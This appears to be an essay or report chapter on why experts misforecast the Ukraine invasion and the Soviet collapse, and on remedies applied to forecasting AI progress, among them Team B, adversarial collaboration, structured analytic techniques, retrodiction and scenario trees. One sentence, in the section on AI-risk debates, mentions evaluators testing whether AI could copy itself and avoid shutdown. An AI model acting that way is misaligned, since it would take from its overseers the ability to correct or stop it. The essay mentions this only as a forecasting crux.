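Most experts who published predictions thought a full Russian invasion of Ukraine unlikely. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, found that these experts usually expected Putin to avoid an invasion because it would bring heavy fighting, sanctions and isolation. The experts were right about the consequences but misjudged how much risk Putin would accept and how badly informed he was. Odom had made a similar mistake about Gorbachev by assuming that a leader would not start something he could not control. Driedger and Polianskii admit that they also expected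 no invasion, and they recommend combining theory with knowledge of the region. Hill had recommended much the same more than twenty years earlier.

American and British intelligence agencies predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but experts failed to foresee how badly the Russian army would fight. *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024) summarises a report on this failure by the military historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien, who studied 181 publications. Most of the analysis came from ten to twenty people at Washington think tanks. They counted tanks, where Russia led by four to one, and aircraft, where it led by ten to one. None of them had seriously studied the Ukrainian army, although it had been fighting since 2014.

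Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, defends the specialists, many of whom had warned against exaggerating Russian strength. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll did so in 2016, but politicians and pundits preferred the image of Putin as a master strategist. If she is right, better experts would have helped only if politicians and pundits had listened to them. She agrees that Western scholars knew little about Ukraine's forces, and blames long-standing priorities in research and foreign policy. Ukrainians were the largest of the Soviet Union's non-Russian peoples, and they were still understudied more than thirty years after Dallin called for work on those peoples.

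*How Defense Experts Got Ukraine Wrong* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) argues that governments should hear from many types of experts, but political science departments stopped hiring specialists on Russia after the Cold War, according to The National Interest. Because universities carried out only some of the reforms, the later failures are a poor test of them. Still, the polls suggest that regional knowledge alone is worth only a few percentage points.

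### Team B

A government can have a second team compete with its experts instead of retraining them. The CIA tried this in 1976. The Senate Intelligence Committee traced the experiment to concern about the steady growth of Soviet nuclear forces and disagreement over what that growth meant. A board of outside advisers to the president wanted independent analysts to examine the evidence. William Colby refused when he was the CIA's director because he doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the intelligence agencies. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment.

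There were three outside panels. One studied Soviet air defence at low altitudes, and another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, on Soviet strategy and aims, became famous as Team B. Its chairman, Richard Pipes, later accused Sovietologists of letting self-interest shape their science.

Team B worked from the same intelligence as the CIA's analysts but concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, not just deter one. It argued that the official estimates had missed this by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. *From the Archives* (2025), published by the American defence think tank NIPP, is sympathetic to Team B's criticisms of the agencies' methods, such as their habit of looking at each weapons programme in isolation. That complaint was reasonable, and Team B, as outsiders, were well placed to make it.

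Team B's own estimates were poor. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the panel's forecast that the Soviet Union would build its Backfire bomber in substantial numbers, perhaps 500 by early 1984. The actual figure was about 235. The panel found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. It called the Soviet economy "large and expanding". The economy was still growing in 1976, but the CIA had been recording its slowdown for years. After the records were opened, Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian and former intelligence analyst, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong.

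Team B's members did not depend on the CIA for their careers, but they were not neutral. The organisers deliberately chose people who took a grimmer view of the Soviet threat than the official estimates did. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* calls them all hard-liners who wanted to end détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. No other team leaned the opposite way, so the exercise could only push the estimates upwards. If an AI company asked a panel of committed sceptics to review its forecasts, the review could likewise only push them downwards.

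### Mixed panels and opposed camps

A panel that includes both specialists and generalists avoids relying on one side's choice of critics. It also has a small advantage that comes from arithmetic. Suppose two people forecast the same event with probabilities *p* and *q*, and a third person uses the average of the two. Whatever happens, the third person's Brier score is better than the average of the first two scores by

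(*p* − *q*)²/4

If a specialist says 25% and a generalist says 10%, the gain from averaging their forecasts is about 0.006. This gain is guaranteed but small, and it disappears when the two agree. In the spring 2026 survey on the length of software tasks, experts, superforecasters and the public gave medians within half an hour of one another, so no average of the three, however weighted, would have corrected the error they shared. Organisers should therefore look for people who make different mistakes rather than people with different job titles.

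Another approach is to have people who disagree work through their reasons together. For *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups read each other's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds.

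| Group | Median chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group still gave a probability more than 150 times as high as the sceptics', and many participants said the arguments had not caused the changes they made to their forecasts. The best crux was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The Institute's larger tournament in 2022 had also changed people's forecasts very little.

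*Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests a reason. It analyses podcast interviews with leading optimists and pessimists about AI, and finds that they differ mainly in their views of cause and effect and their predictions, not in their values. People with different pictures of how AI develops will interpret the same news differently, so a few months of talk may not lead them to agree.

Agreement may be the wrong goal anyway. If both camps had converged on a number, we wouldn't know whether they had found the truth or just grown tired of arguing. The lasting benefit is that each side wrote down probabilities and said in advance what would change its mind, which the Sovietologists almost never did. The same format would suit the question of whether another method will replace today's, because LeCun and the researchers who disagree with him could each name results that only their side expects.

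### Evaluators inside and rivals outside

Outside evaluators can learn what a company knows without owning its shares. METR came closer to this when it visited Anthropic in 2026 than Western economists ever did in the Soviet Union.

But METR depended on Anthropic for access and for permission to publish what it found. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has some reason to soften criticism, as did a Western scholar who needed a Soviet visa. Companies could reduce that pressure by agreeing beforehand on what evaluators will see and may publish, and by committing to several visits. Access also does not guarantee foresight, since METR's team had not expected the speed-up it found.

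Evaluators can measure how quickly the current approach is improving, but they learn little about rival methods that the company isn't developing. To learn about those methods, somebody has to pay researchers to work on them. AI's history somewhat supports this idea, because Hinton's small group kept neural network research going through years when most of the field wasn't interested in it. The funding could be small by the industry's standards. One thousandth of the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to computing would be $1.4 billion, more than LeCun's company has raised.

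Researchers with grants to develop alternatives to language models are not impartial, since they benefit if language models fail. Most of the alternatives will fail, but the experiments are still useful to forecasters, who can watch for a small system that suddenly learns much faster than expected. Suny's experience suggests that grants should come with jobs, since few people will spend years on a subject that hiring committees ignore.

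### AI systems as forecasters

One possible remedy is to have an AI system judge whether AI research will change course, because it has no salary, shares or professorship to protect. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They scored each model on advances that came after its training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, was the best of the six at picking and proposing methods, but not at answering yes-or-no questions or predicting dates.

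| Task | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a described result will be achieved by a given date | 49% correct | 50% by guessing |
| Pick the method that will work from four options | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| Propose a method | 5.0 out of 10 | 3.3 for GPT-4o |
| Say when the result will appear | 6.5 months late (median) | 26 months late for GPT-4o |

None of the six models got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, while answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. Giving the models more of the research available at the time helped but did not close the gap.

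The yes-or-no questions were very hard. Wu and colleagues made many of the false statements by slightly altering real findings. One example concerned whether certain drugs would strengthen morphine's pain relief in mice without increasing its side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no to the true version and yes to an altered one. Even a good forecaster might do little better than guess on such details.

However, people did better than GPT-4o on an easier subset of 100 advances in AI. Given the same background material, they got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and picked the right method 67% of the time, compared with 40%. The researchers recruited them after many of the events had happened, so some may have half-remembered the answers, even though they were asked to skip any events they recognised. GPT-4o was also the oldest OpenAI model in the study, and a comparison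 with GPT-5.4 might have looked quite different.

All six models dated advances too late, partly because of how the test works. It covers only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it leaves out any that a model expected too early and that still haven't arrived. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would look somewhat slow on this test. But AI researchers and superforecasters, who have very different interests, have also expected many recent AI advances too late. Because the models make the same mistake and have no careers, careers are a less likely explanation for it. This evidence is weak, because the models learned from what people wrote and may have copied their caution.

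For the same reason, AI forecasters may be especially poor at imagining a different approach. Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, used models trained on the record of AI research to simulate a year of future papers. The simulated papers were less varied and less novel than those people wrote that year. A forecaster who relied on the simulation would have expected a future too much like the present. Wu and colleagues tested only whether AI can foresee individual advances, not a change of paradigm.

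## Remedies that change how the forecast is made

Another remedy is to keep the same forecasters but change their procedure. Two such proposals came out of Soviet studies, and both would have made specialists consider outcomes their usual models left out.

### Odom's question

Friedrich and Brzezinski defined the totalitarian model by six features: an official ideology, a single party usually led by one man, police terror, a monopoly of communications, a monopoly of weapons and a centrally directed economy. Mass terror ended after Stalin's death, and many scholars concluded that the model no longer applied. In his answers to Abele, Odom suggested that they should instead have used the model to ask how the other five features would work without terror.

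Under Stalin, an official who stole goods or faked figures risked his life. Once that threat was gone, officials kept the power that the single party and the planned economy gave them, but the leadership lost its main way of stopping them from abusing it. Odom would have expected corruption, mafia-like local cliques, a black-market "second economy" and managers who faked their results, all of which flourished under Brezhnev. A specialist who had asked in 1970 what the loss of that threat would lead to would have added decay and fragmentation to the usual list of possible outcomes, which were stability and reform.

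The question leads to the collapse of 1991 only if a second feature is also removed, the state's monopoly of communications, which Gorbachev relaxed. After this had released national feeling among the minorities, Odom said that the effect was easy to predict. But in 1987 he had forecast that Gorbachev only wanted to revive the old system.

The exercise also covers only the features on the list. The division of the Soviet Union into national republics is not among the six, so nobody would have found it by removing them one at a time.

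The same question can be asked about AI by supposing that computation stopped growing and everything else continued. Bengio and colleagues report that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and that a sharp fall in investment would leave progress more dependent on better algorithms. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every 13 months by one estimate and every 8 months by another. Without growth in computation, the combined gain from computation and algorithms, measured on a logarithmic scale, would therefore continue at 28 to 39% of its old speed. The true figure would probably be lower, because many algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. Removing growth in computation thus suggests years of slower progress, an outcome that a forecaster choosing between "the trend continues" and "AI hits a wall"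 might never consider.

### A return to general theory

Lipset and Bence argue that Sovietology failed partly because specialists had lost touch with classic social theory. The classic theorists had written about socialism in general, some of them before the Soviet Union existed, so their arguments did not depend on Soviet statistics or on either model of Soviet politics.

- Karl Marx held that socialism needs an economy productive enough to end scarcity. In a poor country, managers must extract a surplus from the workers to pay for growth, and a new exploiting class appears.
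- Max Weber, the German sociologist, expected socialism to be more bureaucratic than capitalism, and so more oppressive.
- Robert Michels argued in 1911, from a study of socialist parties, that officials end up controlling the party. Socialists might win power, but their officials would become the new ruling class.
- The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning was bound to be inefficient.

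A specialist who took these arguments seriously in 1980 would have had reason to look for stagnation and for a privileged class that no longer believed in equality. Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik, took Michels seriously in a textbook of the 1920s, where he admitted that a new ruling class was beginning to form in the Soviet Union, though he expected educated workers to resist it.

Lipset and Bence claim too much when they say these theories implied failure. Weber and Michels described oligarchies that could last indefinitely. Lipset and Bence also count Joseph Schumpeter among the economists who thought socialism necessarily inefficient, but in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he wrote that of course socialism could work. None of the theories included a date, and the Soviet Union did not collapse until 71 years after Mises published his argument in 1920. General theory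 had also led scholars to their worst mistake about the Soviet Union, the belief that industry and schooling would dissolve ethnic loyalties. Returning to general theory would have given specialists reasons to consider failure, but little idea of how likely failure was.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is research on how technologies develop. Bengio and colleagues attach a historical parallel to each of their scenarios for 2030. The parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. For a slowdown, it is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until they had found the easy ones. Forecasters could not infer either pattern from a scaling law. But they also cannot work out how often technologies stall from two chosen examples.

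### Five techniques from intelligence work

Intelligence agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which make analysts state and challenge their assumptions. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* uses them to address "mind-set", the tendency of analysts to see what they already expect when they interpret incomplete and ambiguous information. Five of the techniques could have helped with the American agencies' 1985 estimate, which ruled out a threat to the Soviet regime.

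**Checking key assumptions.** Analysts meet with outsiders and list everything that must be true for their judgment to hold. They criticise each item, label it supported, uncertain or unsupported, and revise the list. These are the steps in IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)*, which follows a 2015 textbook. In 1985 a group might have listed the assumption that Moscow would use force to hold its empire together, as it had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. It might also have listed the assumption that most non-Russians accepted Soviet rule, which it should have marked uncertain because Western specialists knew very little about that.

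In **devil's advocacy**, one analyst sets out the official judgment and its evidence, picks an assumption that looks weak, and builds the strongest case against it. The other analysts then have to answer that case. In 1985, an advocate could have used Feshbach's figures on infant deaths to argue that the Soviet state was losing its ability to govern.

**"What if" analysis.** Analysts suppose that the event has already happened and work backwards. If the Soviet Union no longer exists in 1992, its leaders must have been unwilling or unable to use the army. Before that, leaders in the republics must have gained support of their own, perhaps through elections, and someone in Moscow must have allowed those elections. The group can discuss how the event could happen without first agreeing on how likely it is.

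**High-impact, low-probability analysis** starts by describing an unlikely event and its consequences, such as uncertainty over who controlled the Soviet nuclear weapons stationed outside Russia. Analysts then sketch several ways the event could happen and what might trigger each. The consequences justify spending time on an event that most analysts do not expect.

**Indicators fixed in advance.** Analysts write down what they would expect to see under each outcome and check the list at regular intervals. A good indicator is much more likely under one outcome than under the others. Food queues were a poor indicator because they were common whether or not the state was in danger. A republic declaring its laws superior to Moscow's would have been a good one. Estonia did that in November 1988, a month before the agencies described "a major retreat" from reform as their worst case.

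The techniques also let analysts raise unwelcome possibilities. In December 1988 Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told a Senate committee that the agency had no study of the forces that might transform the Soviet political system. If it had published one, he said, "people would have been calling for my head." Analysts run less risk in raising such a possibility when a manager has assigned them to play devil's advocate.

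### Where the techniques came from

Most of these techniques did not come from the failure to foresee the Soviet collapse in 1991. Indicator lists date from the early Cold War, when American analysts watched for signs of a Soviet attack. Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent devil's advocate after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973. In 1976 the CIA experimented with having competing teams assess Soviet weapons and intentions.

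Checking key assumptions has a closer link to the Soviet specialists, because MacEachin promoted an early version called "linchpin analysis". Analysts had to identify the main forces behind a judgment ("drivers") and state their assumptions about those forces ("linchpins"). His starting point was his work on arms control rather than the missed collapse. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), officials told him bluntly during that work which analysis was useful to them.

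Later failures did more to spread the techniques. India's nuclear tests surprised the CIA in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, critics demanded that agencies examine alternatives to their main judgments, and Congress required this by law in 2004. By March 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency was teaching the techniques in its foundation courses and had written its own manual for them, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008). The CIA's version gives the Soviet collapse as an example of an event whose consequences analysts should have considered even though they thought it improbable.

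At least one company used scenarios to consider change in the Soviet Union before it happened. Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Royal Dutch Shell, recalled in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that his team wrote a scenario called "The Greening of Russia" in 1983. In it, economic trouble brought reformers to power, possibly including the little-known Gorbachev. Shell cared because a friendlier Soviet Union might sell more gas to Western Europe, which would lower the value of a Norwegian gas field that Shell was considering developing. The scenario described the Soviet Union opening up but did not include its breakup, and Schwartz published his account after the opening had happened.

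### Whether the techniques improve accuracy

Intelligence agencies adopted structured analytic techniques before anyone had shown that they work. Knowt's study notes, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Improving Intelligence Analysis*, list more sophisticated and credible analysis as benefits, but not more precision.

Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, more than any other technique. An analyst lists the possible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In 2018 David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported a test with 50 British intelligence analysts. Half used the technique, which they had just learned, and the rest used whatever method they liked. All of them estimated the probability that a person belonged to each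 of four tribes, and the researchers could calculate the correct answer.

The analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate. But when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, the average error fell by 61%. In a companion study, Dhami, Mandel and Ian Belton found only mixed evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They also found that analysts had skipped some of its steps.

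Devil's advocacy has a different weakness, which is that the advocate is only playing a part. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone was assigned to disagree. Those groups were solving problems, not making forecasts, but an agency that cannot find a real dissenter may still get little from appointing someone to act as one.

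Training in probability has done better. In a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a course that took less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. The trained volunteers' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years. In the first year, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that training in probability helped more than training in building scenarios.

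A forecaster working alone can use a related method called dialectical bootstrapping. They make an estimate, assume it is wrong, think of reasons why, make a second estimate based on those reasons, and average the two. When Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested this in 2009 on the dates of historical events, it improved accuracy about half as much as averaging with another person's estimate did.

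None of these experiments shows whether a technique helps people foresee sudden change. The tribe puzzle contained no surprises, and most of the tournament's questions covered less than a year, so "nothing will change" was usually a good answer. Researchers have hardly tested key assumptions checks or indicator lists, and no one has measured a benefit from either. The reasons to use them are that they take little effort and are meant to catch the kind of error the 1985 estimate contained.

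### Testing a method on the undisclosed past

Sudden changes are rare, so testing a forecasting method on them may take decades. A faster test is retrodiction, in which a researcher predicts what undisclosed evidence about the past will show and checks the prediction when the evidence comes out. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes four ways to do this.

- Historians can end an article with specific predictions about evidence they have not seen, and say how confident they are.
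- They can publish their predictions just before they visit an archive.
- They can look for predictions implied in older books and check them against newly released files.
- Organisers who have already seen a set of documents can hold a tournament in which scholars predict the contents.

In 2000 the political scientists Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth listed what the archives should eventually show if their explanation of Moscow's retreat at the end of the Cold War was correct. A tournament could go further and test whether scholars who prefer the totalitarian model of the Soviet Union predict the documents better than those who prefer the pluralist one. Gill and colleagues report no tournament results so far, and they expect many predictions to be wrong.

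Retrodiction cannot fully recreate a 1985 forecaster's position. Every participant knows that the Soviet Union collapsed, which may help them guess what its leaders were saying to one another. Governments also choose which files to release, and some records no longer exist.

AI forecasters could use the method now, because AI companies keep records that outsiders have not seen. Before OpenAI published its loss record in November 2026, forecasters could have drawn the curve they expected. Anyone who drew a steady decline would have learned as soon as the record came out that they had missed the plateau. Forecasters could now write down estimates of the computation that went into each of those models, and OpenAI could show whether they were right by publishing a single chart.

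### A forecast with a break in it

The techniques become more useful when forecasters attach numbers to the outcomes. Suppose extrapolation gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some milestone within five years. Lindy's law gives a 36% chance of a break comparable to the transformer in that time. Assume that a break is equally likely to speed progress up, raising the chance of the milestone to 80%, or to stall it, lowering the chance to 10%.

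| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of the milestone in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 64% | 40% | 25.6% |
| Progress speeds up | 18% | 80% | 14.4% |
| Progress stalls | 18% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 41.8% |

The headline forecast has changed by less than two percentage points, so the extra work adds almost nothing for someone who only wants to make a single bet on the milestone. But a planner now knows there is more than a one-in-three chance of a world where the right figure is 80% or 10% instead of 40%. Someone deciding whether to build a data centre or write a safety law should want a plan for each of these cases.

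The most important input is the direction of the break. If three breaks in four speed progress up, the total rises to 48%, and if only one in four does, it falls to 36%. The chance of a break hardly affects the total. Doubling it from 36% to 72% would raise the total only from 41.8% to 43.6%, because breaks that speed progress up and breaks that slow it down nearly cancel. How likely a new paradigm is may therefore matter less than whether it would speed progress up or slow it down.

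An even split is hard to defend. The 36% is the chance that something supersedes the transformer, and a new method usually takes over because it works better. A stall could happen without any new method, so it needs its own estimate. The calculation may also count breaks twice. If the trend behind the 40% includes earlier jumps, such as the one from reasoning models, the 40% may already allow for future ones. The chance of the milestone without a break would then have to be about 37% for the total to be 40%.

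The next step is to write down what each branch should look like before it arrives.

| Branch | Evidence to look for | Weak evidence that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| No break | Loss and benchmark scores stay near their trends at several companies | A record on one benchmark |
| Progress speeds up | Outside evaluators find faster progress at several companies, or a small system learns from far less data | A company's claim that AI writes most of its code |
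| Progress stalls | New flagship models from several companies gain little from much more computation, and companies cancel data centres | One disappointing model |

The last column matters because a single event can easily mislead forecasters. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 in 2025, although Bengio and colleagues report that it had improved in line with the scaling laws. Anyone who took its withdrawal as a sign that AI progress was stalling would have been badly wrong about 2026.

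Putting numbers on an indicator shows how much it should change a forecast. Suppose a finding by outside evaluators has a 60% chance of appearing next year if progress is about to speed up, a 10% chance if there is no break and a 5% chance if a stall is coming. If it appears, the chance that progress is speeding up rises from 18% to 60%, and the chance of the milestone rises from 42% to 62%. If it does not appear, the chance of the milestone falls to 37%. A forecaster who had only the 42% figure would not know how much to revise it.

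### What AI forecasters do now

In April 2026, Gopal Sarma and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They acknowledge that extrapolation cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and they recommend monitoring that can detect a break. Yet their analysis largely assumes that current trends will persist. They call another AI winter plausible and list possible causes, including a technical plateau, tighter credit and a public backlash, but decide not to develop that scenario in detail. Because they tell readers what they left out, their report is much better than the 1985 estimate, but it still gives readers no plan for a stall.

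They drafted most of the text with language models from three companies, and say they watched for blind spots that the models might share. Human reviewers checked the facts and citations. The reviewers would find it harder to notice a possibility that neither they nor the models had thought of.

Several of their recommendations resemble the intelligence techniques. They want independent teams to replicate influential models such as Bio Anchors, and "red teams" to construct situations where the predictions fail. They also propose publicly comparing the models' assumptions, which would be a key assumptions check for the whole field.

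Their advice on indicators is less consistent. In the summary they call for concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Later they warn against treating indicators as trip wires, because AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without much change in policy. Forecasters can follow both pieces of advice if crossing a threshold obliges them to reconsider a forecast but not to take any particular action. They would still have to define the threshold precisely. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI writes most of the code but people still have a hand in most changes, so whether AI has automated half of the work depends on whether forecasters count the code it writes or the changes it makes without people.

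Bengio and colleagues do more to describe different futures. For each of four scenarios, they describe what AI can do in 2030 and how it got there. In the scenario where progress stalls, for example, larger training runs bring diminishing returns, investment falls or no major new algorithm appears. They call all four plausible and recommend contingency planning, but give no probabilities, so a government with money for one plan cannot tell which to choose. They also recommend monitoring AI's performance on real-world tasks and the pace of new algorithms, but do not say which results would favour which scenario.

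Evidence that could have distinguished between the scenarios arrived almost at once. According to the February report, AI could complete software tasks about 30 minutes long 80% of the time, and that length was doubling every seven months. At that rate, reaching 3.1 hours would have taken a year and a half, but METR published that figure for a preview of Mythos that spring. If Bengio and colleagues had attached task lengths for 2026 to each scenario, readers could have seen within months that a stall was becoming less likely.

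### The cost of more scenarios

Considering more outcomes can make forecasts worse. In experiments reported in *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The more vividly they imagined each possibility, the more likely it seemed, until their probabilities added up to well over 100% and their accuracy fell. The exercise had the largest effect on foxes, who were normally the better forecasters, because they were more willing to find merit in every scenario.

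Detail adds to the problem by making a scenario seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about relations between Washington and Moscow. One group estimated the chance that the two countries would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first, even though an invasion followed by a suspension is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. A "what if" story about AI, with a named company and a plausible chain of events, could mislead forecasters in the same way.

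The number of scenarios also grows quickly. Applying Odom's question to every combination of the six features would produce 63 cases to study. Each scenario needs its own indicators, and each indicator can give a false alarm. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64%. Officials who hear a warning most years will soon stop listening, much as Sovietologists learned to ignore predictions of collapse.

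False alarms can do harm even when officials do listen. Sarma and colleagues point out that premature rules may favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, a loss nobody will be able to measure. They add that a possible catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution. But they defend planning without agreed probabilities, noting that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. That makes sense for a few grave cases, but planners facing dozens have to choose among them, and they need at least rough odds to do it.

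Forecasters can limit these drawbacks by keeping only the scenarios that would change somebody's decision and merging the rest. They should also make the probabilities add up to 100%, so that raising the probability of one scenario means lowering that of another. In the test with British analysts, this correction and averaging did more for accuracy than the technique the analysts had been taught.
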